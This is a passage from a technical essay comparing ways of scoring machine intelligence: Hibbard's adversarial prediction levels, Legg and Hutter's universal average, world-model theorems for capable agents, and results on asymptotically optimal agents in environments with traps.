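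The evaders in this version are finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of internal states, and in each round its current state and the predictor's last bit determine its next state and next bit. Class m contains every evader with at most m states. Ten bits of memory allow 1,024 states, so class 1,024 includes every evader with ten bits of memory.

Each class is finite, so a predictor can work by elimination. It starts with a list of all the evaders in the class, in any fixed order, and simulates each from its starting state. In every round it predicts the bit that the first evader on the list would play. When the real bit appears, it removes every evader that would have played a different bit. If the list becomes empty, the opponent doesn't belong to the class, and the predictor guesses 0 from then on.

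An opponent from the class always stays on the list, because its simulation always matches it. Each error removes the evader that caused it, so the number of errors can't exceed the number of evaders ahead of the real opponent. This proves that an agent can pass any given level. The proof doesn't cover the computation required, which is enormous because the predictor simulates the whole class at once and the number of machines rises steeply with m.

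At level 1, an evader has only one state, so its bit can depend only on the predictor's last bit. This leaves four evaders: always 0, always 1, copy the last bit, and flip the last bit. Suppose the list has them in that order, and the predictor's bit before round 1 counts as 0. Against "flip", the game goes as follows.

| Round | Prediction | Bit played by "flip" | Evaders left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
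| 1 | 0 | 1 | always 1, flip |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | always 1, flip |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | flip |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | flip |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | flip |

Against "flip", the predictor errs only in rounds 1 and 3. Round 2 doesn't distinguish "flip" from "always 1", because both play the same bit. Against "always 1", the predictor errs only in round 1. Against "always 0" and "copy" it never errs, but it also never distinguishes between them, because it guesses 0 every time and "copy" therefore plays 0 every time. An agent can therefore pass without identifying its environment.

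Brand and Dowe use a cruder learner that moves on to the next candidate after each error without checking which of the others still fit. With the same list, it would make a third error against "flip" in round 4 because it would try "copy" first.

Hibbard's full score is a pair (m, t), where m is the class level and t is the last round in which the agent errs against any evader in class m. A higher m and a lower t are better. The elimination predictor scores (1, 3). It has t = 3 for level 1 but fails level 2, because a two-state evader can alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. This sequence empties the predictor's list in round 2, after which the predictor always guesses 0 and is wrong in every second round.

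A better order improves t. If the list is "always 1", "always 0", "copy", "flip", the predictor plays 1 first. "Copy" and "always 0" then play different bits in round 2, as do "flip" and "always 1", so the predictor can identify its opponent after two rounds and scores (1, 2). No predictor can do better at this level, because whatever it plays first, at least two evaders remain possible after round 1, and they differ in round 2 or later.

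The running-time version has no equivalent of t, because its classes can contain infinitely many evaders. For example, one evader plays 0 for ten rounds and then 1 forever, another switches after a thousand rounds, and so on. A predictor that passes against "always 0" must at some point settle on guessing 0, so it errs when an evader switches to 1 after that point. It can still pass against each of these evaders, but there is no single round after which it makes no more errors against any of them.

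Hibbard also shows that every finite-state agent has a finite level. An agent with k states can't get beyond level k, because an evader with one extra state for the opening round can simulate the agent and play the opposite every time.

### Time to learn

This answers Hibbard's second complaint. In the shrinking version of the Two Coins Game, half the money depends on the first guess, but in adversarial sequence prediction even the first million guesses have no effect on m. AIXI acts optimally from the first step, but every agent that someone could build has to learn by making errors.

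The complaint is a little unfair, because Υ does allow time to learn. The environments that Legg and Hutter admit include games that give no reward for the first thousand rounds. The program for such a game has to specify the delay, which presumably takes extra bits and lowers the game's weight. Υ therefore gives less weight to most of the environments that allow time to learn, but Legg and Hutter want slow learners to score somewhat lower.

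Hibbard's approach also removes the need to decide how much a reward in round 10 should count relative to one in round 1,000. Alexander argues in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that any scheme for discounting later rewards involves endless arbitrary choices, none of which has a known connection with intelligence. The pass standard avoids these choices because no finite stretch of the game affects the result.

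The drawback is that learning can take any length of time. In the finite-state version, t measures the delay, but Hibbard introduces it as a refinement of m, so an agent that scores (2, 1,000,000,000,000) ranks above one that scores (1, 2). At one round per second, the higher-ranked agent would need more than 30,000 years to finish learning. Anyone choosing an agent to use would probably prefer the lower-ranked one.

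### A single failure

The most obvious objection is that one failure cancels any number of harder successes. Suppose an agent predicts every evader with up to a thousand states except "always 1". Its level is 0, the same as a program that always guesses 0. If an engineer improved an agent from passing 10% of the evaders in the next class to passing 99%, m would not change. Legg and Joel Veness make a similar point in favour of Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), arguing that a continuous measure is more informative about gradual progress than a pass-or-fail test such as Turing's.

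Hibbard suggests a softer standard, under which an agent passes an environment by predicting correctly in some fixed share of rounds, above 0.5 and below 1. The share has to exceed 0.5 because tossing a coin achieves that much. The predictor that errs in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would then pass. The agent that fails only against "always 1" would still fail, because an agent must still meet the softer standard in every environment.

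How much this matters depends on how agents fail. The elimination predictor treats all the evaders in a class alike, so it can't fail on one simple evader and succeed on all the others. A system with separate skills could easily have such a gap, and that gap alone would determine its level.

### Only prediction

Another objection is that Hibbard's measure tests a single skill. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) finds matching pennies too narrow to serve alone as an intelligence test. Random players get a respectable average score, and programs that can only play matching pennies may beat humans at it.

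The point about random players applies to average scores but not to Hibbard's measure, on which a coin-tosser has level 0. The point about specialised programs does apply to Hibbard's measure. For example, the elimination predictor can reach any level given enough memory, but it could not play tic-tac-toe.

The game also never requires planning. An agent on the playground slide has to give up a small reward now to get a larger one later. A predictor never faces this choice, because the evader's current state already determines its next bit, and the best move is to match it. The 2014 paper praises matching pennies as an efficient test because every action has immediate consequences, but this is also why the game doesn't test planning.

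Alexander and Hibbard reply that a sufficiently general AI could follow an instruction to act as a predictor, so its level as a predictor would indirectly measure the AI itself. They concede that this measure is only approximate, and that one could just as well tell the AI to play chess and use its rating. They prefer prediction because it is closely connected with intelligence in general, and because the scale has no top. Given any predictor, one can easily construct another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more.

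This is a reasonable way to compare systems already known to be general. But a high level doesn't show that a system is general, because a program that only predicts can have a high level too.

Hibbard also hopes for versions with more than two possible actions. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles such a version, though without the classes. It compares people with language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots of varying complexity. An opponent who tracks a bot's pattern can exploit it fully. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs through a kind of evolution, to find models of the players' behavior. They concluded that frontier language models keep more sophisticated models of their opponents than people do. Fifteen bots are only a sample, so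 success against all of them would not establish a class level.

### Computing power

Hibbard doesn't penalize agents for the computing resources they use. The elimination predictor for level 10 uses the same ideas as the one for level 1, with a longer list and far more memory.

Hibbard's 2008 experiments suggest that resources also decide the game between much smaller programs. A predictor and an evader used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. Each player's table grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the resources and kept them. The game became stable only when Hibbard made the players make more random choices, which simple tables can't learn to predict. The design favours one player taking everything, since winners got larger tables. The experiments therefore show more about how an advantage can grow than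 about how large it is at the start.

By 2011 Hibbard accepted that the quantity of computing resources is an important part of what he measures. He mentions Ben Goertzel's alternative, which adjusts an agent's score for the resources it uses, and a matching pennies tournament whose organiser limits computing resources. But Hibbard still sees a use for measuring what an agent can do regardless of the resources it needs, and Legg and Hutter take the same view. Such a measure seems right for someone who wants to know what a system could achieve or what harm it could do, but it is a poor way to compare two learning methods unless both run on the same hardware.

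### Numbering the levels

The last objection is that the numbers mean little. With Hibbard's suggested list, going from level 103 to 104 raises the time limit from 3k to 4k. A later step might raise it from a polynomial to an exponential, which would also count as one level. Someone who listed the functions in a different order would get different numbers.

Alexander and Hibbard accept this and separate two ideas in the original measure. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The second, which can be replaced, is to measure that growth by position on a particular list. Some comparisons hold under any replacement, because a predictor that beats every evader another predictor beats always ranks at least as high.

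They first show that real numbers can't measure how fast functions grow. Suppose someone gives every function a real number, so that faster-growing functions always get higher numbers and the numbers have no upper limit. Then there must be functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on whose numbers exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + f_n(n). Since g eventually outgrows every one of these functions, its number would have to exceed every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

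Alexander and Hibbard suggest informally that the same might be true of intelligence. There could be an endless series of AIs, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and an additional AI more intelligent than all of them. The argument works only if each significant improvement adds at least 1 to the score. On a scale with an upper limit, such as Υ, the series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, leaving room for the additional AI to score higher.

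An alternative uses ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. A majorization hierarchy assigns a function to each ordinal so that higher ordinals get faster-growing functions. In the slow-growing hierarchy, the ordinal 5 gets the constant function 5, ω gets n, ω·2 gets 2n, ω² gets n² and ω^ω gets nⁿ. A predictor's score is the point in the hierarchy up to which it beats all evaders. A predictor at ω² is then clearly stronger than one at ω·2, and the scores give a rough measure of the difference.

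There is also a fast-growing hierarchy, which begins with n + 1, 2n and n·2ⁿ. Each new function applies the previous one n times. Its steps are coarser but reach much further, so it can distinguish stronger predictors. Either hierarchy has to stop somewhere, and all predictors beyond that point score infinity. It can be extended, but it becomes less and less clear how to do so without arbitrary choices.

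Alexander and Hibbard also try two number systems that contain infinitely large numbers of many sizes. The first, the hyperreal numbers, is built from a free ultrafilter, which Alexander also used for his election among environments. Here the ultrafilter determines which sets of numbers n count as a majority, and f ranks above g if f(n) is greater than g(n) for a majority of n. The score then reflects every difference in growth that holds for a majority. But the ultrafilter is still impossible to exhibit, and there is no standard way to turn the set of levels a predictor has passed into a single hyperreal number. The surreal numbers, a still larger system, do provide a single number, but they are hard to calculate with and require a second arbitrary choice about how to fit the hyperreals into them.

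The remaining alternative is to place predictors in classes instead of giving them numerical levels. Computer scientists say that a running time is O(n²), read "big-O of n squared", if from some point on it is at most a constant multiple of n². A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it beats every evader whose running time is O(n²), and for any computable function there is a predictor that belongs to the corresponding class. Constant multiples don't matter, so the limits of levels 101 to 200 on Hibbard's suggested list all fall within O(n). A predictor belongs to many classes at once, and two predictors may not be comparable. Even so, this is the best answer to the objection for practical purposes, because somebody who learns that a predictor beats every evader in O(n²) knows what it can do without having to look up a level such as 4,017 on the list.

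## What each score proves about a system

The kind of score determines what someone can conclude about a system's abilities from the score alone. The difference is easy to calculate in a small example with thirty environments.

### Four agents and thirty environments

The environments have four levels of complexity, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 environments on levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent gets a value of 1 for passing an environment and 0 for failing it. Each environment has the weight 4^(−level), which is 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 for the four levels. The total weights of the levels are therefore 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and an agent that passes every environment scores 0.9375. These weights are used only to make the arithmetic easy. The universal prior's weights fall more slowly, so it gives the complex levels a larger share.

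| Agent | Fails | Environments passed | Weighted average | Class level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one environment on level 2 | 29 of 30 | 0.875 | 1 |
| B | everything on levels 3 and 4 | 6 of 30 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | one environment on level 4 | 29 of 30 | 0.934 | 3 |
| D | everything on level 4 | 14 of 30 | 0.875 | 3 |

A and D have the same average because one environment on level 2 has as much weight as all sixteen on level 4 combined. Yet A passes all of the most complex environments and D passes none. D's class level is two levels higher than A's.

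A has a higher average than B and passes 23 more environments, but B has the higher class level because A's only failure is on level 2. C and D have the same class level, although C passes 15 environments on level 4 and D passes none.

A class level still limits what the average can be. An agent with class level 2 passes all six environments on levels 1 and 2, which are worth 0.75. It also fails at least one environment on level 3, which costs it at least 1/64. So its average is between 0.75 and 0.922. The same calculation for the other levels gives these ranges:

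| Class level | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 (A) |
| 2 | 0.75 (B) | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.875 (D) | 0.934 (C) |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Each of the four agents is at one end of a range. A has the best average possible for class level 1, and B has the worst possible for class level 2. The two scores can rank them differently because the ranges overlap.

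An agent's average also limits what its class level can be. An agent with an average of 0.875 has lost 0.0625. It can't have failed an environment on level 1, because that would have lowered its average by 0.25, so its class level is at least 1. But it could be A, D, or an agent with class level 2, and we can't tell which from the average alone. We can determine C's class level from its average, because C has lost only 1/256, the weight of a single environment on level 4, so it can't have failed anything simpler.

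### How far an average reaches

The reasoning about C also works for Υ, Legg and Hutter's average over all computable environments. An agent's regret in an environment is the gap between its value there and the highest value that any agent could get there. Let d be the sum of an agent's regrets over all environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

d = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × regret in μ.

No regret is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. For an environment of complexity K, this means that 2^(−K) × regret ≤ d, or

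regret ≤ d × 2^K.

Regret can never exceed 1, so this inequality is informative only if d × 2^K is less than 1, which means that K is less than log₂(1/d). With d = 0.001, the limit is about 10 bits. In more complex environments, the agent could fail completely and still have the same d. The inequality guarantees that regret is at most 0.1 only up to 6 bits.

Improving the agent doesn't help much, because making d a thousand times smaller adds only about 10 bits to the limit. To guarantee anything about a particular 100-bit environment, d would have to be less than 10⁻³⁰.

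An average guarantees more about groups of environments. The environments where an agent's regret is above 0.1 can't weigh more than 10d in total. An average is therefore the right score for someone whose tasks arrive at random with frequencies that match the weights. If somebody draws one of the thirty environments this way, A and D each have a 14 in 15 chance of passing. But if a user's only task is the one on level 2 that A fails, A will fail it every time.

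Legg and Hutter claim that an agent with a very high Υ must perform well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The inequality supports the first claim. The second holds only if the complex environments have a combined weight clearly greater than d. This is plausible for moderately complex environments, since the universal prior gives them a good deal of weight in total. But a high Υ doesn't show which of the complex environments the agent can handle.

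A class level works the other way round. If an agent passes class n, it passes whichever environment in the class someone picks, including one picked to embarrass it. The class level also sets a minimum for the average. Suppose that passing means having a regret of at most ε. Then

d ≤ ε × (weight of class n) + (weight of everything above it).

Better performance within the class can reduce ε but does not change the last term. The agent might fail every environment above level n, as B and D do above their levels. Its class level otherwise proves only that it fails at least one environment on the next level.

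### A shortfall that no agent can avoid

No agent has the highest possible value in every environment, so d cannot be arbitrarily small, although the reasoning above treats it as if it could. In the earlier example with two levers, AIXI pulls the lever that gives reward in the 3-bit environment. The 5-bit environment, which has weight 1/32, gives reward only for the other lever, so AIXI's d is 1/32, and no agent can have a lower one.

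With d = 1/32, the inequality guarantees that regret is at most 1/4 in the 3-bit environment. For the 5-bit environment, it guarantees only that regret is at most 1, which is always true.

Every reference machine has pairs of environments like this. Let k be the complexity of the more complex environment in such a pair. An agent that pulls the wrong lever there loses 2^(−k), and one that pulls the wrong lever in the simpler environment loses at least as much. An agent that chooses at random loses an average of the two amounts. So every agent's d is at least 2^(−k), and the guarantee for single environments can't extend to k bits.

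Lever games are simple, so k is presumably quite small on an ordinary reference machine. If k were 40 bits, no agent's Υ, not even AIXI's, could guarantee anything about how well it does in a particular environment of 40 bits or more.

The gap could be zero if an agent's Υ were compared with AIXI's instead of with the best value in each environment. But an agent could lose to AIXI in some environments and make up for it in others, so a small gap between the totals wouldn't limit the loss in any one environment.

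### From behaviour to what is inside

A score can prove something about how a system is built. For example, a predictor that reaches level 1,024 in Hibbard's finite-state version must have at least 1,024 states, because a predictor with fewer always loses to some evader in the class.

A single defeat by an evader disproves the claim that the agent passes the whole class. A simplicity-weighted average over evaders wouldn't support that claim, because losing to one evader would lower the average by only that evader's weight.

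Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a premise of this kind to reach the more interesting conclusion in their paper's title, *General agents contain world models*. An older version of the idea is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker, because the "model" in their theorem could be a rule that responds to every state with the same action.

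The new theorem is about an agent in a single environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state in the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

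The premise is that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This resembles a class level, except that it grades goals by depth instead of grading environments by complexity. Richens and colleagues then prove that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability P of every transition. The estimate P̂ satisfies

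|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent at depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on each goal gives the same accuracy if the premise holds to a depth of about 1,000. Greater depth can therefore make up for a high failure rate, as long as the bound on failure holds for every goal.

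The method estimates probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose that in a certain state, pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The goal is to press the button ten times in that state and have the lamp light either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these results with its first action. The lamp has a 0.38 chance of lighting at most twice and a 0.65 chance of lighting at most three times. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" when r is 3 or higher. Someone who sees the agent switch at r = 3 can estimate the probability as 3/10.

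With ten presses, a perfect agent would switch at the same point for any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35. More presses narrow this range, so deeper goals allow a more precise estimate of the probability. An imperfect agent's switching point gives a less precise estimate. At r = 2, the wrong bet still has 62% of the right bet's chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.4 could switch too early without violating the premise.

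The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 100 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model, because to reach a state in the next step they only need to know which action is most likely to lead there. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

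Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model, which is a little weaker than what the paper's title claims. They say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. In a neural network, the policy depends on the internal activations, so the information must be there in some form. A gigantic lookup table like Ned Block's could also satisfy the premise, but its entries together would then contain the transition probabilities.

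### If the agent is only good on average

The proof relies on bets near the switching point, because the agent's other bets reveal little. A premise about every goal includes these bets for every transition, but an even average over all goals gives them no extra weight. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, while the number of all goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. An agent could therefore get every bet near the switching point wrong with little effect on its average.

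Real agents don't satisfy the stronger premise, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on random experience in it, repeating the training ten times. More experience made the agents competent at deeper goals. But at every depth and with every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

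The method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error anyway. Richens and colleagues recorded the greatest depth n at which an agent's average regret was at most 0.04. As n increased, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the worst-case bound does when the premise holds. This is good evidence that average competence often suffices, at least in a small environment. But the agents' failures came from limited experience, and nobody tried to build an agent that failed on exactly the bets the method uses.

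Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem for averages. The average is only over the diagnostic bets, so their small number is no longer a problem. This version also allows the agent to choose its actions at random. The agent's regret is the probability that it makes the wrong bet, multiplied by how much worse that bet is relative to the right one. So if one bet has a 75% chance of success and the other 25%, an agent with a regret of 0.04 can choose the worse bet at most 6% of the time.

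One version of Nayebi's bound, with n now standing for the number of attempts in each bet, is

average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret + a term of order 1/n.

The constants depend on the threshold that separates close bets from clear ones. The conclusion is weaker than Richens and colleagues' because it limits only the average error over all transitions, and because more attempts can't eliminate the regret term. With an average regret of 0.04, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.06. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a bound of 0.06 would allow the estimates for 120 of them to be completely wrong.

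An agent might be hopeless at 4% of the transitions and perfect at the rest, and asking it to make longer bets wouldn't reveal any more about that 4%. An average over the right tests can therefore prove that an agent has a world model, but it guarantees only that the model is accurate on average. A premise about every goal guarantees accuracy for every transition.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses an intermediate premise, that an agent meets a regret bound on most tasks of a given depth and violates it only with some limited probability. The result is a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those tasks.

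The tests also have to be informative. Nayebi notes that if the same answer is nearly always correct, an agent that always gives it has very low regret without knowing anything. When the agent can't observe the whole state, Nayebi therefore assumes the test includes enough clear bets of both kinds. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet badly after at least one. If the test has enough such pairs, low average regret rules out that kind of memory.

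Cifuentes keeps the premise about every goal but extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't observe everything. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would get at least half of the best possible chance of success. In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Moving at random is an optimal policy after the first bet, and the proof extracts knowledge only from that bet.

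### World models and the two scores

Each goal in these theorems can be turned into an environment of Legg and Hutter's kind. The agent first explores for a while, then sees the goal, and gets a reward of 1 if it achieves it. If a class contains all of these environments, and passing means meeting the same regret bound, then an agent that passes the class has a model of the world in question. (This assumes that any agent can pass the class, which isn't always so.)

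Υ doesn't support this conclusion. Every program for one of these environments must specify the world's transition probabilities. If this takes 500 bits, all the goals in that world together weigh at most about 2^(−500). Υ could prove something about the agent's knowledge of this world only if d were smaller than that, which the much simpler lever games already rule out. At best, a high Υ could show that an agent tends to learn models of this kind of world.

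Υ also differs from these theorems in that the agent isn't told its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that similarly observe only their own history and don't know which task or environment they are in. Anything such an agent knows about its world must be in its memory, so the paper aims to prove what that memory must contain. It also describes a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that is closer to measures that vary the environment. They showed that an agent with low regret across a range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

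### Certifying a model in pieces

A premise about every goal is hard to satisfy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that isn't optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. Their proof covers deterministic agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal. Errors add up over long tasks. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance at each step, it has 37% of the best chance over 100 steps and less than 1% over 500.

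Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent bets about that transition and certify it if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability and a stated failure rate. The error of the estimate is then at most of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. In their experiments, which also used 20 states and 5 actions, the new bound at depth 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

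They also tried the method in a maze with 625 cells. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. An agent like this would have a low class level because of its failures with the pen and paper, even though it can be trusted with the key and the door.

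The certifier must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data. The method also discards transitions where the agent's choices don't fit the true probability, so the low error among the remaining transitions is partly a result of this selection. The method is useful for checking an agent in a world people already understand, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

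A failed certification is also hard to interpret, because an agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a false model of its world or plans badly with an accurate one. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

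## Why no agent succeeds everywhere, and how averages treat the worst case

A class level requires an agent to succeed in every environment in a class. Whether any agent can do that depends on what counts as success. Under the most natural standard, two very simple environments are enough to make it impossible.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose that in one environment an agent whose first move is left gets a reward in every later round, while an agent whose first move is right never gets any reward. In another environment the rewards for the two moves are reversed. Hutter uses such a pair, which he calls HeavenHell, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

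As in the lever games, either move earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in the other. An agent that tosses a coin can expect half of the best possible reward in each. So if passing requires more than half, no agent passes both, and every agent's class level is below the complexity of the more complex environment. Both programs are presumably only a few bits long on an ordinary reference machine, so no agent could get far up the scale, and AIXI would be near the bottom alongside much weaker agents. Υ works better here because, although every agent loses some of its score on the pair, the other environments still separate good agents from bad ones.

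Even an agent that can recover from its mistakes may have to make many of them. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N possible actions earns a reward, and it does so in every round. An agent can only try the actions one at a time, and for any order it chooses, there is an environment in which the right action comes last. If N is 2³⁰, the agent makes about a billion errors in that environment, which takes 34 years at one try per second. The number of errors is roughly 2 to the power K, where K is the complexity of the environment.

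Predicting a sequence of bits is easier than choosing actions in Hutter's game, because a wrong guess reveals the right answer while a wrong action rules out only that action. Hutter concludes that the complexity of an environment gives a useful limit on a predictor's losses but not on an agent's.

### What could count as success instead

Hibbard ignores any finite number of errors. This works in his prediction game because every round gives the predictor a new chance to match the evader's bit. It doesn't help in HeavenHell, where an agent that makes the wrong first move gets no reward in any later round.

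Measuring regret doesn't help either if the comparison is with an agent that knew the environment from the start. But a designer can leave out environments with traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The paper proves that the agent's regret per round tends to zero if, roughly, an agent can always recover from its bad decisions, and if discounting meets some minor conditions. The recovery assumption excludes games like the one in which a questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in round 13, and a test without such games can't show whether an agent avoids disasters.

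Hutter prefers to judge the agent from its current situation. The wrong first move in HeavenHell then counts as one bad decision instead of the loss of all later rewards. He thinks this is fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. But once an agent is in hell, all its actions are equally bad, so by this standard whatever it does is optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) acknowledges this drawback and says it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

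| Standard of success | Can an agent pass both HeavenHell environments? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the best total reward from the start | No | A single pair of traps ends the scale |
| Only finitely many rounds without reward | No | The same, and learning can take any length of time |
| Close to the best total reward, with traps left out | The test doesn't include them | Says nothing about avoiding disasters |
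| Eventually the best possible from the current position | Yes, every agent does | A trapped agent passes |

### Learning to act optimally everywhere

Lattimore and Hutter apply the last of these standards to all deterministic computable environments, which amounts to requiring an infinite class level. They discount future rewards and, in every round, compare how well the agent does from then on with the best it could still do. If the gap shrinks to zero in every environment, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. If only the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero in every environment, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can make infinitely many serious errors, as long as they become rare enough.

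An agent can meet the strong version for finite classes of deterministic environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes one that acts on the most favourable possibility still consistent with its observations. This resembles Hibbard's elimination predictor, because each failed expectation rules out at least one environment, and a finite class allows only finitely many such failures.

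Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives none, and the discount factor is 0.95. Choosing "down" six times in a row lowers the agent's value by at least 0.13, so a strongly optimal agent never does this after some round T.

A second environment is identical up to round T. After that, the sixth "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never discovers this, so it behaves as before and gets at most 1/2 per round. Choosing "down" from then on would be worth 0.77, so the agent isn't optimal in the second environment. It would have to explore forever to be sure of finding such rewards, but a deterministic agent that keeps exploring for long enough stretches also keeps falling short of the best possible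 value.

The weak version allows for exploration. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets it under the usual discounting. The agent acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its observations so far. In round k it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k rounds. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million rounds, but they never stop recurring and they keep getting longer. No computer could run this agent, because no program can in general find the first computable environment that fits.

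The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter give a discounting rule under which, in round t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond round 2t. If an agent explores as far ahead as it cares about, each exploration then takes up a fixed share of its life, so even its average performance falls short. They proved that no agent, computable or not, can meet the weak version under this rule.

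Randomness makes the strong version possible after all. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero. There is therefore no round after which an environment could change its rules without risk of detection. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from doing so. It considers exploratory runs of every length, because some facts can only be discovered after many exploratory steps in a row. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring goes to zero. The proof covers all computable environments, including random ones, provided the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted.

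### The danger of trying everything

An agent that has to succeed in every computable environment can never rule out that an action it has given up on would pay off next time, which makes it dangerous to itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

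The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan again and again, as long as it keeps getting the chance, including plans that might destroy it. Suppose it stopped following one of these plans. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which following the plan once more would bring the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't ignore the plan forever. If each attempt at a destructive plan has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

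The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. The known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. A more important limitation is that the theorem gives no timescale, so the eventual disaster could come after an hour or after a billion years.

AIXI has the highest Υ of any agent, but Laurent Orseau showed that it isn't asymptotically optimal. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. It can be cautious in a similar way to one of the three researchers, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he realised he might be missing out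 on something enormous.

Cohen and colleagues show how this happens with a simplified version of AIXI that considers far fewer environments. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing action 0. If the agent tries action 1 in round 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore never tries again, even if action 1 would start giving rewards in round 200.

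That decision is sensible for an agent that maximises an average, because the environments where it goes wrong have little weight. Under a standard that requires success in every environment, the same decision counts as a failure. So choosing between the two kinds of score partly means choosing how much risk an agent should take to rule out unlikely possibilities.

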